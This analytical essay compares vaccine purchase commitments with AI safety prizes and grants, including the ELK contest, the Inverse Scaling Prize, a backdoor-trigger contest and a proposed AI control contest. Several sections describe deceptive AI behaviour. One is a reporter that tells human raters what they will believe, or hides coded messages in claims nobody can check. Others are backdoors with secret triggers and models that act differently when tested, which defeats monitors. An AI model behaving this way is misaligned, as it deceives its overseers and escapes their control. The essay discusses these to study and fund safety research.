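Manufacturing a vaccine before its trial results are in would usually be wasteful. Suppose it costs $1 billion to start making a vaccine that has a 30% chance of working. A funder that waits for the results pays only if the vaccine works, so starting early costs an extra $700 million on average. Starting early makes sense if having a working vaccine several months sooner is worth more than about $2.3 billion, which is roughly what the American economy produces in an hour.

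The purchase contracts guaranteed companies a customer, and for some this was enough. Pfizer took no American public money for development, but in July 2020 it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, to be paid only if the regulator authorised the vaccine. Moderna received public money for development as well as orders for doses. The regulator authorised both vaccines in December 2020, after trials showed that each was about 95% effective.

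Manufacturing went less well. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had promised for the end of March. GAO describes shortages of factory space, trained staff and materials, and says that supplies that used to arrive within a week took 4 to 12 weeks. The government helped expand factories and lent staff for quality control. A promise to buy doses would have done little to relieve a shortage of chemicals that every manufacturer needed.

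It is also unclear how much the programme sped up the vaccines' arrival. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were already working on theirs, and other governments were also paying for vaccines. The American money probably sped up supply more than it sped up Pfizer's research. This would fit the record of the pneumococcal purchase commitment, which also involved vaccines that companies already knew how to develop.

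Warp Speed had several advantages that few research programmes share. Scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and work on related coronaviruses had already identified the spike protein on its surface as a good target. Earlier grants had paid for much of that work, and for years of research on the vaccine technologies, so some of the cheap early stages were over before the programme began. Researchers also had a clear test of whether a vaccine worked. They gave thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and counted how many in each group fell ill. Companies could already run such trials and make the vaccines, though they needed more factories.

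HIV shows how much a vaccine's success depends on knowing what to target. Researchers can test an HIV vaccine in much the same way as other vaccines, and large companies have been willing to try, but the virus mutates quickly and evades the immune system. After decades of work and several large trials, nobody has produced a vaccine that protects people well enough to use.

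## Prizes in AI safety

Nobody has a test for alignment equivalent to counting who fell ill in a vaccine trial, so sponsors of AI safety prizes have either relied on judges' opinions of the entries or set a problem much narrower than alignment. All the contests in this table finished before 2025 and dealt with much weaker models than today's. Their research is now of historical interest, but they are still most of the evidence on how people respond to such prizes.

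| Contest | What it asked for | Entries | Prizes | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | Any good idea about alignment | About 100 in four rounds | 17 | $60,000 |
| ELK prize, 2022 | A way to train an AI to report what it knows | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Tasks that larger models do worse | 99 | 11 | $55,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | Ideas on two alignment problems | 118 | 7, plus 5 honourable mentions | $5,000 to $16,000 per prize |
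| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Essays challenging the funder's views on AI | 135 | 6 | $225,000 |

### Rewarding good ideas

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize with money from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. They asked for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas and accepted blog posts as well as papers. The first round drew more than 40 entries in two months, and the three raised the payout from the planned $5,000 to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*).

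Interest then fell. The second round drew 37 entries and paid $15,000 (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 2 winners and next*, 2018). The third had 12 participants and paid $10,000 (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). The fourth had 10 entries and paid $20,000, and the organisers then closed the prize (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, 2019). The four rounds paid $60,000 in all. NunoSempere's forum summary, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, gives a total of $50,000, but the amounts it lists for each round add up to $60,000.

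The average payout per entry rose from under $400 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, so money alone doesn't explain the decline in entries, although entrants couldn't know in advance how few rivals they would have. Slepnev thought nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He thought prestige mattered more, and that it shrank as the number of entries fell. He also thought novelty had attracted many of the early entrants. One reader suggested in the discussion of the last round that beginners had given up because the winning entries looked so polished. Slepnev came to think beginners needed small, steady rewards and mentors more than a competition.

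The prize did cause some research. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first round, said that his post had sat one-fifth written in his drafts for months and that he would probably not have finished it without the prize. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third, said that she would otherwise have written up her research agenda much later or not at all. But first prize in the second round went to a 67-page paper, and one reader objected that its authors were already working on it. Christiano replied that he wanted people who do good alignment work to have plenty of money, and that if the prize rewarded only additional work, every winner would have to make it look as though they had needed the prize. That is a reasonable defence of a retroactive prize, but it means not measuring how much extra research the prize causes.

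### A prize for surviving counterexamples

In January 2022 Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), set a much more specific problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what its camera will see. A thief covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place. The AI may know that the diamond has gone, but a person watching the video doesn't.

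ARC wants a way to train a "reporter", a program that reads an AI's internal state and answers questions truthfully. People can mark the reporter's answers only where they know the truth themselves, so a reporter that gives the answers a person would believe gets the same marks as one that answers truthfully from the AI's internal state.

Entrants could win money without solving the ELK problem, under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Prizes for ELK proposals*. ARC published a list of features the world might have that had defeated earlier proposals. It offered $5,000 for any training method that handled the whole list, so that ARC had to think of something new to break it. It offered $50,000 for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

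One group of entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers differ between situations that look the same on camera. ARC replied that the reporter could use the AI's internal state as a source of randomness to generate a different plausible story each time. That objection was already on the list, so the best of these proposals received only $1,000.

Others suggested rewarding answers that help a second AI with some task. A reporter could cheat by hiding information in its choice of words, and some entrants prevented this by restricting its phrasing. ARC then had to imagine a reporter that sends coded messages through claims nobody can check, such as claims about what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC counted this as a new assumption about the world and awarded those entrants prizes.

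According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded eight people a total of $70,000 from the first batch of 30 proposals. ARC eventually gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, so nobody won the $50,000 prize. The quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. ARC later published a paper on a related open problem that it called central to its approach to ELK, so the contest had not settled the question.

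This way of judging has the advantage of needing no agreed definition of success. A judge can rule out a method by describing how it fails. But a proposal that survives may still have a flaw the judge didn't think of. ARC could therefore use this test to pay for progress, but not to decide when someone had solved the problem.

### Paying for bad news about larger models

Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which they do worse, because such tasks might reveal harmful behavior that training encourages. In one winning task, the model is asked to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and write "fonder".

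Each entrant submitted at least 300 test examples and results from the GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which showed whether an entrant had only found a quirk of GPT-3. They also hired people to check the official answers, because anyone could produce inverse scaling by marking correct answers as wrong.

The Inverse Scaling Prize offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 each and third prizes of $5,000 each. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) reports that the organisers awarded only third prizes, to 11 winners. Many entries showed inverse scaling without making a strong case that the failure would matter in the real world. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, the organisers' announcement, says they wanted the grand prize to go to robust problems with major long-term relevance.

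Most of the findings did not hold on a larger model. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks, using the contest's own prompts, on a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still declined steadily with size on only four tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on those four.

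Despite the recovery, Google's largest model still did about as well as guessing or worse on several tasks. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well on three of the winning tasks, but they also show it correcting a spelling mistake that the prompt had told it to copy. The organisers were right to hold back the top prizes. The contest still produced a useful set of tests, and the recovery showed that a trend in small models may reverse in larger ones. Open Philanthropy supported the contest with $49,500, a small sum for these results.

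### Two contests of ideas, and a sponsor that went bankrupt

AI Alignment Awards invited entries on two problems. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. *Corrigibility* is an AI's tendency to let people correct it or switch it off. Open Philanthropy supported the contest with $75,000. AI Alignment Awards received 118 entries and published the judges' comments on the seven winners.

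When the organisers announced the plan, some readers had objected that entrants could submit essays of about 500 words, that students would do the first round of judging, and that the senior judges came from a small circle of alignment researchers. One critic thought a machine-learning professor would conclude that the field had plenty of money but couldn't find any senior outsider to take its ideas seriously. The organisers replied that they had chosen people who could judge work on these two problems. Both sides had a point, because few people outside that circle had worked on either problem.

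In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and his colleagues, offered up to $1.5 million for essays that substantially changed its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned and the prize ended before the deadline for entries, so people who had spent weeks on an essay had no sponsor to pay them. Economic models of prizes include the chance that the sponsor won't pay, but few entrants would have worried much about that risk when the fund had been giving away tens of millions of dollars.

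Open Philanthropy ran a contest on similar questions in 2023, with a fixed sum for the best entries. *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records $225,000 in awards. The Future Fund had tied its largest prizes to how far an essay moved its probabilities, which would have given it a reason to claim that the essays hadn't changed its mind. Open Philanthropy only had to pick the best challenges to its views. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, told a reader on Open Philanthropy's behalf that the winning essays had not collectively moved the judges much and that other staff might have chosen different winners.

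Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports that Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that had not entered the contest. Open Philanthropy called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already given the institute two grants totaling $6.3 million for future research, 28 times what it paid all the contest's winners combined.

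### Two small prizes in 2026

Delaney's *AI safety prizes* (August 2026) describes a contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000. They had put a *backdoor* into a model that anyone could download. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger, which contestants had to work out. The sponsors could check answers immediately because they had planted the backdoor. Outside a contest, a developer who suspects a backdoor doesn't know whether one exists.

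The Corrigibility Research Fund awarded retroactive prizes of $27,000 and $48,000. A retroactive prize changes what people do only if they expect another one, as a participant in the debate over closing the AI Alignment Prize argued in 2019. He thought sponsors should commit to a prize for years, because researchers won't spend six months on an idea unless they believe somebody will still be paying at the end.

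### A billion dollars for alignment

Holden Karnofsky has suggested a prize of about $1 billion for solving an important alignment problem, though the figure is largely a placeholder. The argument for it is that most of the world's best mathematicians and computer scientists don't work on alignment, and a sum that large would get their attention. In autumn 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, spent about 16 hours estimating what such a prize would achieve. He warned that his estimate was rough and probably contained mistakes.

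He guessed that people had spent a million hours on P versus NP, one of the seven Millennium Problems, and multiplied by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years. He guessed that a reasonably successful alignment prize would attract one-fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours, which is about 5% of the 3.1 million hours he thought people had spent on AI safety up to then.

A $1 billion prize that attracts 175,000 hours of work costs about $5,700 an hour. He expected a $100 million prize to attract nearly as much work, which would cost about $570 an hour if it attracted the same amount, or $710 if it attracted 80% as much. The first two rows of this table are his, and he gave the second a 5% chance. Each of the other two rows changes one of his assumptions.

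| Assumption | Hours of research | Cost per hour at $1B | Cost per hour at $100M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fortieth of 7 million hours | 175,000 | $5,700 | $570 |
| One-quarter of 7 million hours | 1,750,000 | $570 | $57 |
| The other six problems drew 250,000 hours each | 62,500 | $16,000 | $1,600 |
| Nine in ten of the entrants' hours would have gone into alignment anyway | 17,500 | $57,000 | $5,700 |

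The Millennium Problems are a poor baseline whichever row is right. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $7 million for all seven, so by the same method it bought mathematicians' time at $1 an hour. That is obviously wrong, because mathematicians work on these problems for their fame and beauty, and worked on most of them long before the prizes. The estimate assumes that money could buy alignment one-fortieth of the attention that a century of prestige brought to mathematics. The author later doubted the comparison and suggested starting from existing alignment prizes instead.

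The ELK prize cost about $1,400 per proposal. If the average proposal took 20 hours, which is a guess, ARC paid about $70 an hour, not counting its own time. That's much cheaper than any $1 billion prize in the table, but it wouldn't scale, because even with 197 proposals, ARC found that people kept arriving at the same ideas.

Under the free-entry condition, entrants who care only about money will together put in work worth the prize multiplied by its chance of being won. If they value their time at $100 an hour and think there is a 1.75% chance that anyone will win, they will spend 175,000 hours on a $1 billion prize but only 17,500 on a $100 million prize. So the assumption that a tenth of the money would attract nearly as much work can't be right for people who enter for the money. It could be right for people who enter for the glory, but a prize smaller than $100 million might attract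 them too.

The cost per hour is also less alarming because the sponsor pays only if somebody wins. With a 1.75% chance of a win, the expected cost of the $1 billion prize is $17.5 million, or $100 an hour. However, the sponsor has to keep the rest in reserve, and Rethink Priorities worried that a famous prize nobody won would embarrass a young field.

For comparison, $1 billion would pay 2,000 researchers $500,000 each for a year, for a total of about 4 million hours of work. Rethink Priorities lists very large salaries as a possibly better use of the money, partly because employees work full-time, while contestants may spend only a few evenings on the problem. But salaries cost the full $1 billion whether or not the researchers find anything, and the funder would have to find 2,000 people worth hiring, which a prize doesn't require.

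A colleague of the author's raised a harder problem. The prize adds little if it attracts people who already work on alignment, and the outsiders most motivated by money may not be the best researchers. There is also a good chance that the winner would be a large AI company that wanted the solution anyway. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Problem and turned down the $1 million prize. It might accept $1 billion, but the larger prize would have done just as little to bring about the solution.

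### Prizes for hardware

Oscar Delaney favours prizes where a sponsor can describe the target in technical detail, and thinks devices for checking how people use AI chips are the most promising case. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for modifying data centres so that they can run finished models but can't train new ones. Governments might want this if they agreed to limit training and didn't trust each other to comply. Delaney suggests that a sponsor could commit to buying a set number of such devices, or offer a prize for a prototype that meets stated standards of cost and quality.

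This is a much better target than "solve alignment", but success is still hard to test because the device has to defeat people who want to train models in secret, possibly with a government's help. If experts hired by a sponsor attacked it for three months and failed, that would not prove that an intelligence agency would fail too. Data centres also have to agree to install it. The utilities that offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator handled a similar problem by making most of the money depend on sales. A purchase commitment could do the same by paying only for devices that a data centre has installed and inspectors have tested.

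Delaney is pessimistic about specifying alignment, or even a narrow part of it, in that much detail. A sponsor could still promise billions of dollars if a diverse panel of safety researchers became highly confident that someone had solved it. Delaney doesn't think one big prize at the end is the best approach, because he expects progress to come in many small steps. Annual prizes for the best papers would reward those steps, but they would take up a lot of expert judges' time.

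He also argues that prizes suit funders whose investments are growing fast, which may include people with shares in AI companies. A funder who pays in a few years rather than today might have more than twice as much to give. One reader replied that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the researchers do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a researcher values £2 million next year no more than £1 million now. The objection is correct, and researchers without savings are even worse off because they have to pay rent in the meantime.

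Another reader proposed avoiding specification altogether. Under his "rolling hindsight prize", a jury would award $10 million to whoever did most to make things go well in a given year. A new jury would judge that same year again annually, until ten juries had judged it. Covering ten years this way would take 100 awards, worth $1 billion in total. Later juries could correct earlier ones, which suits safety work whose value takes time to show. But researchers would have to guess the opinions of jurors who might not be chosen for a decade, and the juries would have to decide who made things go well. In a third reply, a reader argued that prize enthusiasts overrate the size of the purse and underrate the work of finding entrants, giving them quick feedback and making it cheap for them to take part.

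### What a specification leaves out

Part of the alignment problem can be stated precisely. Delaney suggests a contest in *AI control*, which is research on using AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The sponsor would train a strong model to misbehave, and entrants would use a weaker model to build a supervisor. The supervisor would have to catch a minimum share of the bad actions within a limit on computing power. The sponsor could score entries because it would know which actions were malicious. The rules would also have to limit false alarms, or a supervisor that flagged everything would win. ARC Prize has shown that people will compete for years over a target like this.

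The weakness is that a score covers only the kinds of failure the sponsor thought to include. If a supervisor catches every malicious action in 3,000 independent tests, the sponsor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions of that kind. Showing the same for 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests. No number of tests would show how well the supervisor handles a model that can tell when it is being tested, or a method of attack that nobody has invented yet. Vaccine trials have much less of this problem, because a virus can't detect a trial and act differently during it.

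Rethink Priorities lists some targets that the Future Fund had considered, including reverse-engineering every part of an image-recognition network of a certain size and making image recognition almost impossible to fool without reducing its accuracy. Both are hard, and the second is easy to score. Someone could achieve either without showing whether a much more capable system will do what its designers intend.

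So the sponsor can either set a target that anyone can check but that may turn out not to matter, or ask for what it really wants and rely on opinion to judge the results. Delaney sees a version of this problem in *interpretability*, the study of what goes on inside a model. Progress on some of its problems is easy to check, but the field changes direction so quickly that a prize for a particular approach could be out of date within a year. That is acceptable if the prizes are small and the sponsor replaces them often, but it makes less sense to tie up $1 billion for a decade.

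Someone may still find a theorem whose proof would settle an important part of alignment, and ARC is working toward one by requiring that a method work even in the worst case. But a sponsor has to state the theorem when announcing a completion prize, and alignment researchers don't agree on which questions matter most.

### Judges

When a prize has no precise target, the outcome depends on the judges' discretion. The ELK judges knew their problem better than anyone, yet Alignment Research Center admitted that they made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It said it had no doubt made mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. Such flaws are tolerable when a contest awards 32 small prizes, but the losers would sue if a single $1 billion prize were judged this way.

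A demanding panel also weakens the incentive. If ten judges all have to agree, and each would independently accept a correct solution 90% of the time, a team that had solved alignment would have only a 35% chance of being paid. The prize would then have to be almost three times as large to attract the same effort. Requiring only eight of the ten votes would raise the team's chance to 93%, but it would also make a persuasive wrong answer more likely to win.

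In a small field, the best judges and the best entrants know each other and are sometimes the same people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 for his Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) proposals, but ruled him ineligible because he was on its board. Outside judges would look more independent, though they would need months to learn the subject. Sponsors could use both kinds of judges and publish the reasons for each decision, which would at least let other people spot bad ones.

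### Access to models, and improving them by accident

The ELK prize was for theoretical work, so entrants needed little besides time. Empirical research is harder to open to outsiders because some failures appear only in the largest models, which outsiders usually can't inspect or retrain. The Inverse Scaling Prize addressed this by having companies run the entries on their private models. This worked well, but the companies chose which models to offer, and a team at Google needed a larger model to discover that most of the trends did not continue.

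Jane Street and Patel solved the access problem by using a model that anyone could download. But a method that works on an open model may not work on a more capable private one. A sponsor could ask companies for supervised access as part of the prize, or pay for computing time in advance, much as DARPA paid some of its vehicle teams in advance. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the leading companies. This would stop company teams from winning on resources alone, and outsiders are also more likely to care about the money.

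Prizes can also speed up AI in general. Rethink Priorities worried that outsiders with little interest in the risks would compete for the money and find ways to make models more powerful. The Inverse Scaling Prize, for example, collected tasks on which large models fail. Developers can use such a list to improve their models, and a model that handles negation and unusual instructions better is both safer and more useful. The prize was only $55,000, so its effect was surely trivial next to that of AI companies' own spending on finding such faults. A $1 billion prize for making models reliable would be a greater concern, because reliability is what companies are trying to sell. Prizes for devices that verify what chips are doing carry less of this risk.

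### Whether AI can do the judging

Delaney thinks waiting may also help with judging, because advanced AI systems could later evaluate entries that would now take up scarce experts' time. This is already plausible for some prizes. A computer can check a formal proof, and an AI could have sorted the ELK proposals into families and matched them against the known counterexamples.

An AI judge would be less useful for picking a winner. Suppose a contest has 1,000 entries, only one of them sound, and the AI correctly classifies 90% of sound entries and 90% of unsound ones. It would pass about 101 entries, of which 100 would be wrong, and there would be a 10% chance that it had rejected the sound one. This would save the human judges nine-tenths of their reading, but they would still have to look for the sound entry among those that passed. If entrants used AI to write ten times as many entries,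 the human judges would have as much to read as before.

A sponsor can test how good the AI judge is by mixing in old proposals with known flaws, which works for the kinds of mistake people already understand. For a prize on alignment itself, the sponsor would also have to trust the judge's honesty, and nobody knows how to make sure an AI reports what it knows, which is the ELK problem. An AI could still be useful as a critic if people can check each flaw it points out, but they would have to trust it when it reports no flaws.

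## Grants and large bets in AI safety

AI safety funders have spent far more on grants than on prizes. The five finished contests paid out less than $1M in total, while Coefficient Giving committed $352M to AI safety work in August 2026 alone. Grant-makers don't have to define a solution before paying, but they do have to decide whom to pay. In 2026, two funders of alignment research made different choices. UK AISI's Alignment Project spread its money over 60 projects, while Coefficient Giving put a much larger sum into one new organisation, Resolution.

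| | Alignment Project | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £27m (about $36M) | $108M, plus $52M with conditions |
| Recipients | 60 projects, typically £50,000 to £1m each | One organisation, aiming for 40 to 80 staff |
| Selection | Over 800 applications, 101 shortlisted | Direct talks with one team |
| Time taken | Five months from deadline to announcement | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |
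| Conditions | Monthly payment against milestones | The $52M depends on hiring and computing needs |

### Sixty projects

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* first asked applicants for an outline, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team, and turned down about seven in eight. Each shortlisted team was then to have four weeks to improve its proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors was to assess the revised proposal. Nearly 60% of the shortlisted proposals won funding, so an applicant's chances depended mostly on the outline.

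The winning projects rest on quite different assumptions, so the failure of one would be weak evidence that the others will fail. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI systems, which, unlike employees, can be made to forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

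Judges and applicants overlap here too. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

The institute normally pays a month in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones, which makes the grants a little like a staged prize. A project that spends £25,000 a month therefore has to cover the first £25,000 itself, which is easy for a university but could be hard for a new non-profit. The institute may pay in advance in exceptional cases. Milestones also discourage a team from dropping a plan that no longer looks sensible, unless its sponsor is willing to change the milestones.

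At the end of each project, staff compare a final report with the agreed outcomes. This will show whether the teams did what they promised, but a team could deliver every theorem on time without affecting how anybody trains a model. The institute could also ask the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out whether they did the work anyway. Their answers would give a rough idea of how much of the funded work would have happened without the grants, though there are far too few funded and unfunded teams to detect a modest difference in research quality.

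When UK AISI announced the winners in February 2026, it said that applications for a second round would open that summer, but no second round seems to have followed. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Several of the people who ran the project left to start Resolution, and their departure probably made a second round harder to run. In October the government promised the institute another £120m, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions no new alignment grants.

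The gap also affects the first 60 projects, whose teams don't yet know who will fund the next step if their work goes well. A broad portfolio of small projects is more useful if someone is ready to fund that step.

### One new organisation

Resolution started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It brings together people from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called the award "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026).

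A new organisation has no results, so funders must have relied heavily on the founders' records. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at UK AISI and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus.

Besides the urgency, Coefficient Giving's other reason for making larger grants quickly is that it expects a wave of new donors. It argues that money today is worth more than the same money in two years because organisations take time to hire and plan. A group that expands now would also be ready to use the new donors' money well.

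Staged funding usually ties later payments to whether the research is working, but Resolution's last $52M depends on whether it manages to hire and how much computing it needs. The team therefore has no need to choose quick, safe problems to collect the money. However, an organisation can hire 80 good people to carry out a poor plan and still qualify for more money.

Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, Resolution wants strong reasons to believe it will be safe. Resolution will pursue several lines of research and acknowledges that all of them could fail. One aim is to prove that, under certain assumptions, a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if training continues long enough. Real neural networks may not satisfy these assumptions, so the researchers also plan experiments to bring practice closer to the theory.

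Resolution would also count evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result. This is an honest goal, but it makes failure difficult to recognise. If Resolution reports in 2028 that its main approaches have all run into obstacles, alignment may really be that hard, or another team might have found a way round. A proof that no method of a certain kind can work would settle the question for that kind, but a list of failed attempts would not. The funder and the team would do well to agree on what evidence they would accept before anyone has a result to defend.

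Resolution is one of Coefficient Giving's many bets. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $351M in 2025, so its largest grant would be less than a sixth of that total. It also approved more than $70M over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control, and $68M over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Twelve days after the first conversation, it agreed to give the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10M towards an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

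Spending $160M the way the Alignment Project spent its £27m would have been hard. At the project's average of £450,000, the money would have paid for about 265 grants. UK AISI would have had to fund a third of its applicants instead of one in thirteen, including more than 160 it had rejected at the outline stage. Some of those were probably good, but the average grant would have been worse. A funder with that much money has to find many more applicants, make larger grants or wait.

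### Earlier attempts

The Long-Term Future Fund has made small grants since 2017, many of them to individuals for a few months of research or study. Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 of its grants from 2018 and 2019. He judged 11 at least as successful as expected and six disappointing, and found too little information to judge the other six. That is a respectable record for speculative grants, but it rests on one person's judgement, and he had no rejected applicants for comparison.

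In July 2023, OpenAI made a large bet on its new Superalignment team. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years, and asked it to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI in that time. Less than a year later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received its 20%. The episode shows that such promises can be unreliable, because OpenAI owned the computers and could give them to somebody else whenever it had a more pressing use for them. It is poor evidence against putting many researchers in one team, because this team never had the resources that were supposed to make it work.

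ARIA, a British research agency built partly on DARPA's model, set aside £59m for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to check an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world to guarantee a limit on the risk. One organisation was to receive £18m to develop the machine learning. ARIA dropped that award in 2025 because general-purpose models were improving so fast, and turned to mathematical tools that any AI system could use. ARIA's *Funded projects* now places the programme under a broader theme, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Changing course was sensible, and a director with a flexible budget could do it. The episode also shows how quickly a detailed plan for AI research can go out of date.

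In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) opened a broad call for technical proposals. It listed 21 research areas, expected to spend about $40M and asked for a first application of no more than 300 words. In 2026, Coefficient Giving committed four times that amount to Resolution alone.

### The case for putting researchers together

Some alignment experiments need more computing power than a small grant can buy. The Alignment Project partly solved this by offering cloud computing along with cash. Resolution doesn't plan any large training runs. It wants computing power for small and medium-sized experiments and for AI models that help with the research, and anyone with money can buy that in small amounts. Unlike a particle accelerator, this computing doesn't require a large minimum investment.

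Security is closer to a real threshold. AI companies now delay releasing some of their best models, and Resolution thinks they may be unwilling to share these models with outside groups that haven't invested in security. If adequate security cost each organisation $5M a year, one with 60 researchers would pay about $83,000 per researcher, while ten with six researchers each would pay over $800,000 per researcher. Smaller groups could try to share a secure site. Resolution hopes to share its tools for automating research with smaller groups, but isn't sure how this would fit with the security that companies might require.

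Short deadlines are another reason to work in one place. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview with him. Groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only four to six times before then, while people who share an office can talk every day. Resolution also argues that its lines of research depend on each other. Timaeus's work might show when in training to adjust a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be. The former UK AISI researchers' work on supervising very capable systems might show what it should be.

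However, a short deadline is mainly a reason to start several attempts at once, as Nelson argued about aircraft, and those attempts don't all need the same employer. A short deadline also leaves no time to replace a team that turns out badly. Some of Resolution's research doesn't suit a short deadline either. It has recruited a group that studies the basic theory of agents, and a member of that group writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. The work may still be a good investment in case superintelligence arrives later, but then a short deadline isn't a reason to fund it.

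The third argument is that AI companies offer salaries and shares that universities can't match, and an ordinary research grant does little to change that. Resolution will pay well above academic and non-profit rates, but it won't offer anything like the companies' shares.

How much Resolution's hiring helps alignment research depends on where its staff come from. Hiring someone who would otherwise have worked on a company's products clearly adds to the field, but hiring someone from a small alignment group helps only if they do better work at Resolution. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse, and it doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. The Alignment Project, by contrast, paid economists and physicists to work on alignment. If most of them would otherwise have studied something else, its grants may have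 added more alignment research for the money, even if Resolution's staff turn out to be better at it.

### The case for keeping them apart

People on both sides of this argument accept that nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. Because of this uncertainty, Resolution plans to run a portfolio of approaches inside one organisation. A handful of research directors will choose their own problems and staff, and all will report to Irving.

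A portfolio of this kind can still fail all at once, because its parts share a leader, a funder and access to the same models. If five independent teams each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If the five teams are instead in one organisation, there might be a 30% chance that a failure at the top ruins all their work. Each team would then need a 16% chance of success in the absence of such a failure to bring the overall chance back to 41%. Daily contact between good researchers might well improve each team's chances that much, but nobody has measured this effect in alignment research. Separate teams can share weaknesses too, which would lower the 41% that Resolution has to beat.

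The same worry applies to funders. Resolution is starting with a single funder and hopes to find others, but they may not give it an independent opinion. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving grant-maker writes that the organisation is advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. If those funders follow its advice, they could all turn down a project that Coefficient Giving has misjudged.

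The other reason to spread money is independence from AI companies, which neither model fully achieves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all support the Alignment Project. OpenAI says its £5.6m paid for additional projects that had already passed review, and that the company did not influence the selection. But the project's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were members of the coalition from the start.

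Resolution stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak up if it found only obstacles. It also thinks safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and worries that the same could happen to its own. Its independence is limited because it needs the companies' models, and because much of the new philanthropic money it expects would come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public.

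### Who has time to choose

Large grants also save the funder's time. A grant-maker who can investigate ten proposals a year will give away $5M if the average grant is $500,000, and $100M if it is $10M. Coefficient Giving expects a new grant-maker to direct more than $30M in the first year. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, if a funder hires one fewer grant-maker, the money that person would have given away usually sits in an account for another year.

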